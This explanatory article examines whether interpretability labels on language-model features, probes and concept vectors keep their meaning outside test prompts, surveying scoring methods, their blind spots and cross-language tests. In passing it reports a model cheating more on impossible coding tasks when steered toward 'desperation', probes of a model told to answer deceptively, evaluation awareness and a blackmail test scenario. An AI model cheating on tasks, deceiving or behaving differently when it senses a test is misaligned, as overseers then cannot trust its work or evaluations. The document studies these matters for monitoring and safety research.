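# Do interpretability labels found on test prompts still hold when a language model is in open-ended use?

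## What is an interpretability label, and what would it mean for one to generalise?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn from data, so developers know how they trained a model but not what it learned. Interpretability researchers look for recurring patterns in the numbers that a model computes and give them short names, called labels, such as "legal clauses", "harmful requests" or "deception". In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the search for readable structure in networks back to the 1980s. Simple classifiers that read properties off a network's internal numbers became common between 2016 and 2019, and by mid-2024 researchers could extract features from models with billions of parameters.

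In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character feels a given emotion, with 1,200 stories for each of 171 emotion words. From the model's internal numbers on the stories about desperation, they computed a vector (a direction in the space of those numbers) and labelled it "desperate". They then measured the model's activity along this vector in very different text. The activity rose while the model worked on a programming task whose tests kept failing, and again in a long coding session when the model wrote that it had used 501,000 tokens (units of text) and still had tasks left.

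The vector may represent desperation in both the stories and the coding session, which would justify using the same label for both. But it may instead represent something else they share, such as urgency or a resource running out. The words whose probability the vector raises most include "urgent" and "bankrupt", which fit those labels about as well as they fit "desperation". The stories alone cannot show which label is right, because desperate characters tend to be short of time or money too.

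### Tokens, layers and activations

Before a language model processes text, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model passes these lists through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture of most current language models, each layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network transforms the result for each token separately (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*). The list of numbers computed for one token at one layer is an activation. The model uses the last layer's activation to compute a probability for every possible next token. A conversation of 10,000 tokens in a model with 40 layers produces 400,000 activations, each containing hundreds or thousands of numbers.

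A neuron, a single number within the feed-forward network, is hard to label because it often responds to several unrelated things, a property known as polysemanticity. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. It does this by giving each concept a direction, a particular combination of many neurons, so each neuron takes part in many concepts. A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. The slight overlaps between these directions rarely do much harm, because any one passage involves few concepts.

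For this reason, researchers now label directions more often than neurons. A feature is a direction or unit in activation space that researchers treat as carrying one piece of information. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a feature purely geometrically, as a subspace, and leave its meaning as an empirical question. Under this definition, researchers make a claim about a feature's meaning only when they label it.

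### Where labels come from

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no list of concepts to begin with. It is a separate network, which researchers train to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned dictionary. For an activation *x* it computes

*a* = σ(*W*enc *x* + *b*enc)  and  *x̂* = *W*dec *a* + *b*dec.

Here *a* has one entry for each feature in the dictionary, σ is a function that sets weak entries to zero, and *x̂* is the reconstruction of *x*. The columns of *W*dec are the feature directions. Training rewards a close reconstruction and a small number of active features, without regard to what the features mean. After training, a researcher, or more often another language model, looks at the passages on which a feature is most active and writes a short description as its label. The automated version is called auto-interpretation. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026),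 a study of how AI agents use tools, labels features this way and treats the labels as aids to the reader, not as definitive names.

To train a probe, researchers first choose a property, such as whether a statement is true, and then look for a direction in the model's activations that matches it. They collect texts with and without the property and train a simple classifier on the activations. A linear probe learns a weight vector *w*, which is the direction, and a constant *b*. It classifies an activation vector *x* as having the property if *w*·*x* + *b* is above zero. The classifier learns whatever differences help separate the two collections, so if the true statements also happen to be shorter, it may be detecting length instead of truth.

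A concept vector is even simpler to make. Researchers average the activations on texts that show a concept and subtract an average over other texts. For the "desperate" vector, they averaged from the fiftieth token of each story onward, because the emotion should be apparent by then, and subtracted the mean across emotions. They also removed the main directions in which activations vary on emotionally neutral text, since these had sometimes influenced the readings.

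Researchers can change a model's activations along a direction as well as measure them. In steering, they add a multiple of the direction *v* to the activations *x* while the model runs, replacing *x* with *x* + α*v*, and see how the output changes. Steering towards "desperate", for example, made Claude cheat more often on impossible coding tasks. A negative α pushes the activations the opposite way, and ablation removes a feature's contribution.

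### Three claims behind one label

People who call a feature "desperate" may be making any of three claims. The detection claim is that the feature is active when the concept is present and inactive otherwise. The use claim is that the model's computation depends on the feature, so that changing it changes the output in the way the label suggests. The prediction claim is that an observer can use the feature to predict how the model will behave on inputs that nobody has tried. These claims are easy to confuse. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as claiming more than the method supported, though much depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes".

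A probe can detect a property through features that the model largely does not use. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, which they had instructed to answer deceptively. They broke the probe's direction down into SAE features and ranked these by alignment with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. Ablating features that ranked high on both flipped the model's answer on 13 to 27 per cent of statements, depending on how many were removed. Ablating features that only the probe relied on flipped 6 per cent, and ablating random features flipped 1 per cent. When the team ranked features on half the data and ablated on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2 against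 8.5 per cent, so the difference is one of degree. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports a similar lack of overlap in two smaller open models.

The use claim can also hold where a label is wrong about detection. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) compared the words a feature is most active on with the words it makes more likely. A feature for the word "primary" was active on that word but useless for steering; at high strength, it made the model repeat "school". Another feature reliably steered text towards hair, but none of the words it was most active on were among the hair words it promoted. Labelling it "hair" because of its effects would misdescribe what activates it. Few features scored high on both counts. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the same split in an image model that counts objects. Some middle-layer activations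 influence the answer although a probe can barely read the count from them, while a probe can read the count from final-layer activations that no longer affect the answer.

A component can also predict a model's behaviour without helping to cause it. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. The rules "as many opening as closing brackets" and "properly nested" fitted the training strings equally well. Only a new kind of string, such as ")(", where the numbers match but the order is wrong, could show which rule a model had learned. Using only the familiar kind of string, Li and colleagues examined attention heads, the components that determine which tokens feed into the current one. Some heads tracked the places where nesting broke down, and models with such heads usually applied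 the nesting rule to the new strings. But ablation showed that some of these heads worked against the nesting rule, even though their presence predicted that the model would follow it.

Those experiments also give a reason for caution about interventions. The effect of ablating a head on familiar strings correlated only weakly with its effect on unfamiliar ones. Because these are tiny models on an artificial task, the result shows that the effects can differ, but not how often they do so in a commercial model. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that if changing an activation makes a model refuse harmful requests, this supports a conclusion about the tested conditions, but not about new jailbreaks (prompts crafted to get round a model's safety training). *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still lists detecting generalisation failures as a significant challenge for the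 field.

### Precision and recall

The detection claim is the easiest to quantify. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 test prompts, 500 of which fit a label. The feature fires on 450 of the prompts that fit and 25 of those that don't.

| | Fits the label | Does not fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 450 | 25 | 475 |
| Feature does not fire | 50 | 475 | 525 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

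The label's precision, the share of firings that fit it, is 450/475, or 94.7 per cent. Its recall, the share of fitting prompts on which the feature fires, is 450/500, or 90 per cent. The false-positive rate, the share of non-fitting prompts on which the feature fires, is 25/500, or 5 per cent. An SAE feature is exactly zero on most tokens, so any other value can count as firing, but a probe or concept vector gives some number for every token, so somebody has to set a threshold for firing. Raising the threshold usually increases precision but lowers recall.

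Reading only the passages that activate a feature can show a label's precision but not its recall. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) points out that a list of harmful requests that activate a "harmful requests" feature cannot reveal the ones it misses. Tian, Tian and Hu had a language model write new texts resembling each feature's activating passages and counted how often the feature fired on them. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability on a standard automated test, 82 (about 6 per cent) fired on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. That share may be low partly because they had already excluded nearly four-fifths of the features they sampled, which fired too rarely or did not respond reliably to shortened versions of their own passages.

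One cause of such gaps is how SAEs learn. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE that must keep few features active does better with separate features for "pig" and "mammals except pigs" than with a "pig" feature and a general "mammal" feature that both fire on pigs. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, gives the example of a "starts with S" feature that misses an arbitrary 5 per cent of the tokens that start with S.

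Low precision is the opposite fault. In an example from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), a feature was active in 97 per cent of the places that matched its automatically derived description, but only 56 per cent of its activity fell in such places. (The paper gives the first figure as precision and the second as recall, because it treats the description as the prediction and the feature's activity as the truth. For the label, as defined above, it is the other way round.)

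Precision and recall depend on the texts used to measure them, as well as on the feature and the label. Both can therefore change under a distribution shift, meaning a difference between the texts on which someone checked the label and those on which they rely on it, even if the model stays the same. A label generalises for the detection claim if its precision and recall hold up on the new texts, for the use claim if interventions still have the effect the label suggests, and for the prediction claim if forecasts based on it still come true.

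### How open-ended use differs from test prompts

Test prompts are inputs that somebody selected or wrote for testing. In open-ended use, nobody fixes the inputs in advance. People hold real conversations with the model, set it long tasks and connect it to other software. The differences that matter for labels include the following.

- Language and style: a feature whose label came from English sentences meets the same content in Russian. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) treats every label about content as an implicit prediction that the feature will respond however people write that content.
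- Subject: a truth probe that learned from statements about cities and chemical elements meets a dispute over a tenancy agreement.
- Length and number of turns: the "desperate" stories ran to about a paragraph each, and the coding session to half a million tokens.
- Text that the model wrote itself: a researcher's test statement is fixed, but in a conversation the model also processes its own earlier answers, mistakes included.
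- Tool use: an agent that searches files or runs programs has to process error logs and tables, which look little like the prose behind most labels.
- Rarity of the concept: half the prompts in a test may involve deception, against perhaps one conversation in many thousands, and precision then falls even if the feature responds exactly as before.
- Recognition of a test: a model may register, openly or not, that someone is probably testing it, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Sofroniew and colleagues used an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a blackmail scenario because the final version showed too much of it.

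The half-million-token coding session differs from the desperation stories in subject, style and length. If the label does not fit there, we cannot tell from that session alone which difference was responsible. Even if the label seems to fit, urgency and a shrinking budget would also explain the reading.

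## How are labels made and scored, and what do the scores miss?

Sofroniew and colleagues had 171 emotion vectors, few enough for people to look at one by one. An SAE can have a million features, so researchers usually have language models write and check the labels. Feldhus and Kopf trace this method, called auto-interpretation, to Bills and colleagues at OpenAI, who in 2023 used GPT-4 to label every neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. Other researchers have since extended the method to SAE features.

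### From passages to a label and a score

Take an invented feature, number 4,117, that nobody has labelled. Researchers run the language model on a large collection of text, here 2 million tokens, and record how active the feature is on each token. It is active on 400 of them. They keep the passages where it is most active and cut each down to a few words on either side of the active token:

- "your rent is now three weeks overdue"
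- "a final notice for the overdue invoice"
- "interest on any unpaid balance"

A second language model, the explainer, receives these passages with the active words marked and writes a short description of what they share. For feature 4,117 it writes "overdue payments".

A further model, the judge, then tests the label on passages that the explainer did not see. Bills and colleagues used simulation: the judge reads the label, predicts how active the feature will be on each token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real activity. Simulation is expensive, so later researchers mostly turned to simpler questions. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, a system for auditing labels, use three scores:

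- Detection: the judge receives whole passages and uses the label to pick out those that activate the feature.
- Fuzzing: the passages have some words marked, and the judge decides whether the marks fall on the words where the feature is really active.
- Embedding: there is no judge. Software turns the label and the passages into vectors and measures whether the active passages lie closer to the label than the silent ones do.

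*Sparse Transformer* (2026), which presents a language model designed to have readable neurons, uses detection, which remains a standard measure. For each of 100 neurons, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description and then used it to sort 20 new passages into those that activated the neuron and those that didn't. There were 10 of each, so guessing would score 0.5. The sparse model averaged 0.866, compared with 0.605 for a conventional model that predicts text equally well.

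### Why the strongest examples mislead

Suppose only 40 of the 400 tokens that activate feature 4,117 concern overdue payments, with an average strength of 8. The other 360 concern lateness of any kind, such as delayed trains and missed deadlines, with an average strength of 2. The label "overdue payments" then has a precision of 10 per cent, and "lateness" would be a better label. Whether a detection test reveals this depends on how researchers choose the ten active passages. The table assumes a judge that applies the label strictly and gets all ten silent passages right.

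| Choice of the ten active passages | Passages that fit the label | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| The strongest ones | 10 | 1.00 |
| In proportion to strength | about 3 | about 0.65 |
| At random from all 400 | about 1 | about 0.55 |

The feature and the label are the same in every row. Someone who trusts the first score and later sees the feature fire in a customer's conversation about a late train would wrongly conclude that the customer owes money.

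Researchers found this problem before they automated labelling. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, can turn a sentence into a list of 768 numbers. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) treated each number as a neuron and read the sentences that gave it the highest values. For neuron 221, the top sentences among 164,246 questions from the website Quora were about the meanings of songs. Among 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones began with a date and reported an event. Among a sample of 198,085 sentences from novels, the top ones described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each dataset suggested a clear but different label for the same neuron.

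The study found similar results for neurons other than 221. Two annotators read sets of ten top sentences for randomly chosen neurons, and both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets, compared with 14 per cent for sentences picked at random. Across the study's four datasets, the average neuron had 2.5 different patterns. Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested randomly drawn directions, and both annotators found patterns about as often as they did for neurons, in 82 per cent of the sets.

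Their main explanation is the way BERT arranges sentences. It places sentences from the same source so close together that a simple classifier could tell with high accuracy which dataset a sentence came from. It also places sentences with similar content near one another. The sentences furthest along any direction within a single dataset are therefore likely to be neighbours with similar content, and a reader can mistake that similarity for the meaning of the direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues did find some meaningful directions, along which a word became steadily more or less common. These patterns often held only within one dataset, so a label that is correct for Quora questions can be useless for novels.

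One remedy is to collect passages from more varied text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) gives two reasons why its own labels may escape the illusion. The passages that most activated each neuron came from at least two parts of The Pile, a large and mixed collection of text, and the neurons it studies each promote one particular next word, which likely makes them more consistent than neurons in general. The paper notes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activity came from only one sort of text, and it did not examine weaker activity. Mixed text helps with differences between datasets, but the problem with feature 4,117 is in its weaker activity. Mixed English text also does not show whether a label holds in other languages, which researchers have tested separately.

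### What the test passages leave out

The labels for GPT-2 XL neurons came with simulation scores, and few of the scores were high. Feldhus and Kopf count about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons at 0.8 or above. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, count about 1,700. Either count is less than 1 per cent of the total. Huang and colleagues drew 300 of these high-scoring labels for a harder test.

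For each label, Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit it and write a sentence around each, then checked whether the neuron was active. To find activations that the label didn't cover, they searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether those passages fitted the label. On average, the neurons were active on 64 per cent of the text that fitted their labels (recall), and 50 per cent of the text that activated them fitted (precision). (Huang and colleagues call the first measure precision and the second recall, as *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* does.) A neuron labelled "days of the week", for example, was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but inactive on "Thursday" in another. Across the 300 labels, a higher simulation score did not go with a better result (the correlation was −0.1), though all the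 scores lay between 0.8 and 1, which leaves little room for a correlation to show.

They also worked out how a wrong label can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The simulation score used ten passages, the five with the strongest activity and five at random. The strongest five all contain "2000", as the label predicts. The label fails only on "2001", so one of the five random passages must contain that year for the score to fall. If a share *p* of all passages contains it, the chance of this is

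1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ ≈ 5*p*.

If "2001" appears in one passage in a thousand, the chance is about 0.5 per cent, so the label will almost always score perfectly even though the neuron is silent on half of what the label covers. Detection with randomly chosen silent passages has the same weakness for any concept that is rare in ordinary text, including those that matter for safety, such as deception.

A feature may fail to activate on text that fits its label because the label is too broad, or because the feature responds unreliably to a concept that the label describes correctly. The test by Tian and colleagues isolates the second possibility by using no labels. It measures a feature's sensitivity, which they define as the probability that the feature activates on new texts similar to those that already activate it. To estimate this, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activated the feature,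 made up of the ten with the strongest activation and five sampled with a preference for stronger activation, and had it write ten new ones. In early trials, adding a label to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, which Tian and colleagues attributed to overly general labels.

The test depends on the new texts being similar to the passages that activate the feature. To check this, annotators compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature with that feature's activating passages, without knowing which were which. They rated 79 per cent of these texts indistinguishable from the activating passages, compared with 83 per cent of real activating passages judged in the same way. The features therefore failed to activate on some texts that people could not tell apart from those that did activate them. Sensitivity was weakly correlated with the usual interpretability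 score (0.24), so a good score does not reliably predict sensitivity.

Larger dictionaries made the problem worse. In a set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 2B model, average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 with 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million. The share of similar texts that a feature missed roughly doubled, from about 7 to about 14 per cent. Tian and colleagues then tested seven SAE designs with up to 65,000 features on two small models. Sensitivity fell with size in every design, including the Matryoshka SAE, which was built to avoid the problems of large dictionaries. The team filtered out rare and unreliable features, which removed about half of the features in the 65,000-feature SAEs and nearly four-fifths in the largest, so the averages are weak evidence about rare features.

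Two known effects of SAE training help to explain the decline. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary divides one concept among several features, so that "mathematics" becomes "algebra", "geometry" and so on. This need not be a problem if the labels become equally specific. In feature absorption, a specific feature such as "pig" activates in place of a general one such as "mammal". An explainer would still label the general feature "mammals", because the passages where it is active don't show that it misses pigs.

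Kim and colleagues describe a feature in an SAE for Gemma 2 9B that was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own feature. Both features' labels were accurate, and the odd boundary between them became clear only when an expert compared their passages. For someone monitoring a model in use, a feature's inactivity is therefore weaker evidence than its activity. If a "harmful requests" feature stays inactive throughout a conversation, the requests may have been harmless, or a different feature may have been active on that kind of harmful request instead.

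### One label on many features

A label can also be true of a feature and still fail to identify it. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 SAE features that experts had labelled by hand in an earlier project on two language models. (His two source lists contain 470 and 277 features, 747 in total, and the single duplicate he mentions does not explain the difference.) The experts had used 235 different labels, an average of 3.07 features per label, and 82.1 per cent of the features shared their label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" appeared on 101 features.

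McCann also measures the loss in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Singling out one of 722 features takes log₂ 722, or about 9.50 bits. If *n*ₐ features carry label *a*, then somebody who knows a feature's label still needs on average

Σₐ (*n*ₐ / 722) log₂ *n*ₐ = 2.85 bits

to single it out. A label thus supplies about 70 per cent of the information, and the uncertainty that remains is like a choice among seven features.

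Features in different layers could deserve the same label, such as "plural nouns", because a model may carry the same information through many layers. The sample also overstates how often features share labels in general, since 13 of its 15 most common labels concern singular and plural forms. Features from a wider range of subjects would probably share labels less often. A more serious problem is that the experts' notes describe some "plural nouns" features as active in algebra, some in scientific writing and others in several languages. A researcher who shows that one "plural nouns" feature works on informal conversation has learned nothing about the one active in algebra, but a reader who saw only the labels would think they were the same.

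Detection scores don't show whether a label would fit another feature equally well, because each test involves only one feature. The judge sees a passage and a label and predicts whether the feature is active. If two features have the same label and are active on the same test passages, their scores must be identical. McCann's proof covers only that case. A "plural nouns" feature that is active only in algebra can score lower if the test includes passages outside algebra that contain plural nouns but don't activate the feature. McCann argues that features with the same label mostly overlap enough to hide the problem, but he did not test this with a judge model.

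He proposes a discrimination score as a remedy. The judge receives one passage that activates the feature but not a similar neighbour, and another that does the reverse, then uses the label to decide which passage activates the feature. A label that fits both passages equally well scores about 0.5. With eight neighbours and four pairs of passages for each, this takes about 32 times as much computation as one detection score. He also suggests a method that needs less computation, which is to divide the detection score by the number of features that share the label. But that would cut an accurate "plural nouns" label to a hundredth of its score merely because plural nouns are common.

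### Would people catch what the scores miss?

Kim and colleagues built DECODE to put human judgement back into the process. It shows the user a feature's passages, labels from three models, and the detection, fuzzing and embedding scores. The user then assigns one of five diagnoses.

| Diagnosis | What the user finds | Source of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Well explained | The labels match what the passages share | None |
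| Missed syntax | The labels omit a shared surface pattern, such as a word ending | The explainer |
| Missed context | The labels omit a shared topic or tone | The explainer |
| Noisy activation | The passages have nothing in common | The SAE |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept at an arbitrary boundary | The SAE |

Three experts each spent about two hours on an SAE with 16,384 features. Each made final diagnoses of about 90 or 100 features by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest. By this estimate, 45 to 51 per cent of the features were well explained and 43 to 46 per cent were noisy. If this is roughly right, better labels would not help with most of the failures, since a noisy feature has no correct short label.

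To see what the scores alone would miss, Kim and colleagues used the 233 features that at least one expert had diagnosed by hand. An automatic rule based on scores and similarity classified 58 per cent of the noisy features as well explained and only 10 per cent as noisy. The experts recognised between 67 and 87 per cent of the noisy features. The rule was better at recognising well-explained features, finding 84 per cent of them against the experts' 55 to 75 per cent.

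The comparison has weaknesses. One author settled the correct diagnoses, with help from a language model, and DECODE had steered the experts towards difficult features, so the 58 per cent may not hold for typical features. The comparison also depends on a low cut-off, since an average score of 0.35 was enough to pass, although guessing gives 0.5. The classifier agreed poorly with the reference diagnoses on features that no expert had examined, so the estimates for the whole SAE are rough. Still, the experts and the scores were wrong in different directions. The scores were biased towards accepting labels, which is the more dangerous error for anyone who relies on a label outside the laboratory.

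### Good scores from random networks

A test of what a network has learned should give low scores when the network is untrained. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked this on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the learned parameters with random numbers of the same mean and variance, trained SAEs on the activations of the trained and randomised networks, and had Llama 3.1 70B label and score 100 features from each SAE. In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and randomised networks largely overlapped. In the smallest, the trained network scored higher, which agrees with earlier work on a one-layer transformer.

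The scores did carry some information, however. They fell to about the level of guessing in a control condition where Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared. The randomised networks had learned nothing, but they still turned the same word into similar activations each time, and an SAE can pick that up as a feature. These features mostly responded to one word or a few, so a label such as "the word 'bank'" can be accurate and deserve its high score. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, but the scores did not reflect this difference.

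In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one version, they let the feature directions move only slightly from their random starting points. The partly randomised SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, to test how many an SAE would find. Three of the four SAE designs found 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all of them among the most common, even though the SAEs accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. The fourth found 43 per cent. Real activations may have a different structure, but if SAEs perform similarly on them, the features that researchers label will represent common patterns much better than rare ones.

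These results and the random directions in BERT limit what can be concluded from a high score. A high score is evidence that the label matches the feature's activity on passages like those in the test. It is not evidence that the feature matters to the model, or that an abstract label is right when a simpler one, such as a single word, would score as well. This matters for open-ended use because the labels "the word 'lie'" and "deception" may score alike on test passages but predict different activity when a model deceives somebody without using the word "lie".

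### What better descriptions gain

Some of these failures arise because each feature gets only one short label, and researchers have tried to relax that limit. Some have models describe single activations in free text. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, still label features but allow several labels for each. PRISM collects 1,000 passages from the top 1 per cent of a feature's activity, rather than only the few that activate it most strongly. It sorts them by meaning into five groups, and a language model labels each group from its 20 most active passages. One GPT-2 XL neuron that earlier work had called possibly monosemantic responded to several unrelated things.

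Output-based descriptions draw on the words that a feature makes the model more likely to produce, whereas most labels describe only the text that activates the feature. They suit features such as one that steers the model towards writing about hair but activates on other words.

Kopf and colleagues compared both approaches with existing labels. A language model wrote ten texts that fitted each label. The label's score was the AUROC, which is the chance that one of these texts activates the feature more strongly than a random text does.

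| Features | Best existing label | PRISM, average of five | PRISM, best of five | Output-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 SAE features | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

PRISM's best label scores clearly higher for neurons, which often respond to several things. But the "best of five" column picks the label after all five have been tested, while the older methods had only one attempt. The average PRISM label is no better than an existing one, and someone who sees the neuron fire in a new conversation has five labels and no score for which one applies there. For the Gemma features, even the best of the five scores lower, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Output-based descriptions score slightly higher in one case and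 lower in two, but the test measures only what activates a feature, not the effects these descriptions are meant to capture.

The scores in the last row are low, but Tian and colleagues, using SAEs from the same Gemma family, found that features were active on 85 to 94 per cent of new texts. They wrote their texts from a feature's passages, while Kopf and colleagues wrote theirs from its label. The two teams also selected features and measured activity differently, so the comparison is not clean. Still, the gap suggests that much of the loss on new text occurs when a model summarises a feature's passages in a few words that cover more than the feature does.

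## Do labels survive a change of language, wording or subject matter?

To find out which difference between two texts makes a label fail, researchers have to change one thing at a time. A Russian translation of an English sentence has the same meaning but differs in language, alphabet and word order. With Serbian, researchers can change only the alphabet, because people write it in either Latin or Cyrillic letters and a fixed table converts one script into the other without loss. For example, "kafa" (coffee) becomes "кафа". If a feature is active on one version and not the other, the meaning cannot be the reason.

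### One sentence in several forms

In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne took 300 sentences from news reports, children's books and travel guides, along with professional translations of the sentences into Russian and Serbian. Software converted the Cyrillic Serbian into Latin script. Claude Opus 4.6 reworded the English sentences and translated the new versions. Native speakers then corrected 4 per cent of the rewordings in English, 9 per cent in Russian and 29 per cent in Serbian. Karne also paired each sentence with an unrelated one of similar length.

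Karne ran these texts through Google's Gemma 3 27B and recorded which SAE features were active on the last token of each. In the middle of the model, this was about 22 of 16,384 features. The measure of similarity between two texts was the Jaccard index, which is the number of features active on both texts divided by the number active on at least one:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

If two texts activate 22 features each and share 12 of them, the index is 12/32, or about 0.38. If they share five, it is 5/39, or about 0.13. The averages across all 62 layers were as follows.

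| What differs | Texts compared | Mean Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin | 0.73 |
| Wording | English and reworded English | 0.63 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| Script, wording and language | English and reworded Russian | 0.39 |
| All of these and meaning | English and an unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 |

An English sentence and a reworded Russian version of it shared far more features than two unrelated sentences did. An index of this overlap peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, whose SAEs were trained differently, gave lower figures but a similar pattern. Many features therefore seem to respond at least partly to content. But the index compares whole sets of features, so it cannot show whether any one feature fits its label.

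### The same features, sentence by sentence

Karne tested the labels on features that were active on both the English original and the reworded Russian version of a sentence. The labels came from Neuronpedia, a public directory of features, and Karne kept only features whose labels a language model classified as being about content. A feature that really represents "diseases and conditions" should also be active when the same sentence appears in Serbian. The table shows how often features were inactive on each version, in per cent.

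| Layer | Reworded English | Original Russian | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

At layer 53, features missed Serbian sentences about four times as often as reworded English ones and about twice as often as Russian ones. At layer 16, the ratio of Serbian to English misses was only 1.4. Part of the gap between Serbian and English comes from how Karne selected the features. Each had to be active on one English and one Russian version of the sentence, which made it more likely to be active on the other English and Russian versions too. Karne therefore treats the gaps between languages as upper bounds.

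The comparison between the two scripts avoids this problem, because neither Serbian version was used in the selection. Features missed the two scripts equally often at layer 16, but by layer 53 they missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin (95 per cent interval 1.23 to 1.48). Rewording the Serbian sentences changed the miss rates by only one to three percentage points. Gemma's tokenizer splits Cyrillic into more tokens than Latin (about 2.3 per word compared with 2.0), but this difference explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in how many features the two versions shared.

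Karne favours the explanation that features work best on the kinds of text the model saw most in training. English accounts for 40 to 45 per cent of pages in a large crawl of the web, Russian for 6 or 7 per cent and Serbian for less than 0.3 per cent. Serbian websites use Latin script more than Cyrillic. Miss rates rise as the text becomes rarer, but with only three languages, two of them closely related, this pattern is suggestive at most. Karne also speculates that the gap grows with depth because later layers are more specialised for particular languages.

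The measurements also cover only the last token of each sentence, so a feature counted as a miss may have been active earlier in the sentence. For example, a feature labelled "Olympic athletes" could have been active on the Serbian word for "skier" and inactive by the end of the sentence. Miss rates could therefore be lower for someone who monitors every token.

### Is the feature at fault, or the label?

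A miss can have two different causes, and Karne's examples include both. A feature labelled "mice" was active on the English, Russian and Latin Serbian versions of a sentence about diabetic mice, but not on the Cyrillic Serbian one. The label fits the sentence, but the feature fails to respond to one way of writing it. Another feature, labelled "emergency preparedness", was active on the same three versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners whose demands were unclear, and again not on the Cyrillic Serbian one, but its label doesn't describe the sentence in any language.

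Karne read 60 of the missed cases to see how common each cause was. In 92 per cent of them, the label at least partly described the feature's strongest examples. The missed sentence contained the labelled concept in only 58 per cent, or 42 per cent on a strict reading. In the other cases, the feature had been responding to something else all along. These percentages are rough because Karne was the only annotator and could see which script each feature had missed. The check also covered only misses, and the label may not have fit the sentence in a similar share of the successes.

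If "emergency preparedness" is simply a poor description, an explainer that sees more varied passages might find a better one. But no rewording will make the "mice" feature respond to Serbian in Cyrillic script. Its label could at most state the feature's range, for example "mice, in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian". A more general feature may be active on the Cyrillic sentence instead, so the "mice" feature's failure to respond does not prove that the model has lost the content.

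### A change of subject

It is less clear whether two texts involve the same concept when they cover different subjects than when one is a translation of the other, because a translation keeps the content. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) studied changes of subject in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, using the concept of answerability, meaning whether a model can answer the question it is given. They used SAEs with 131,000 features for an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2.

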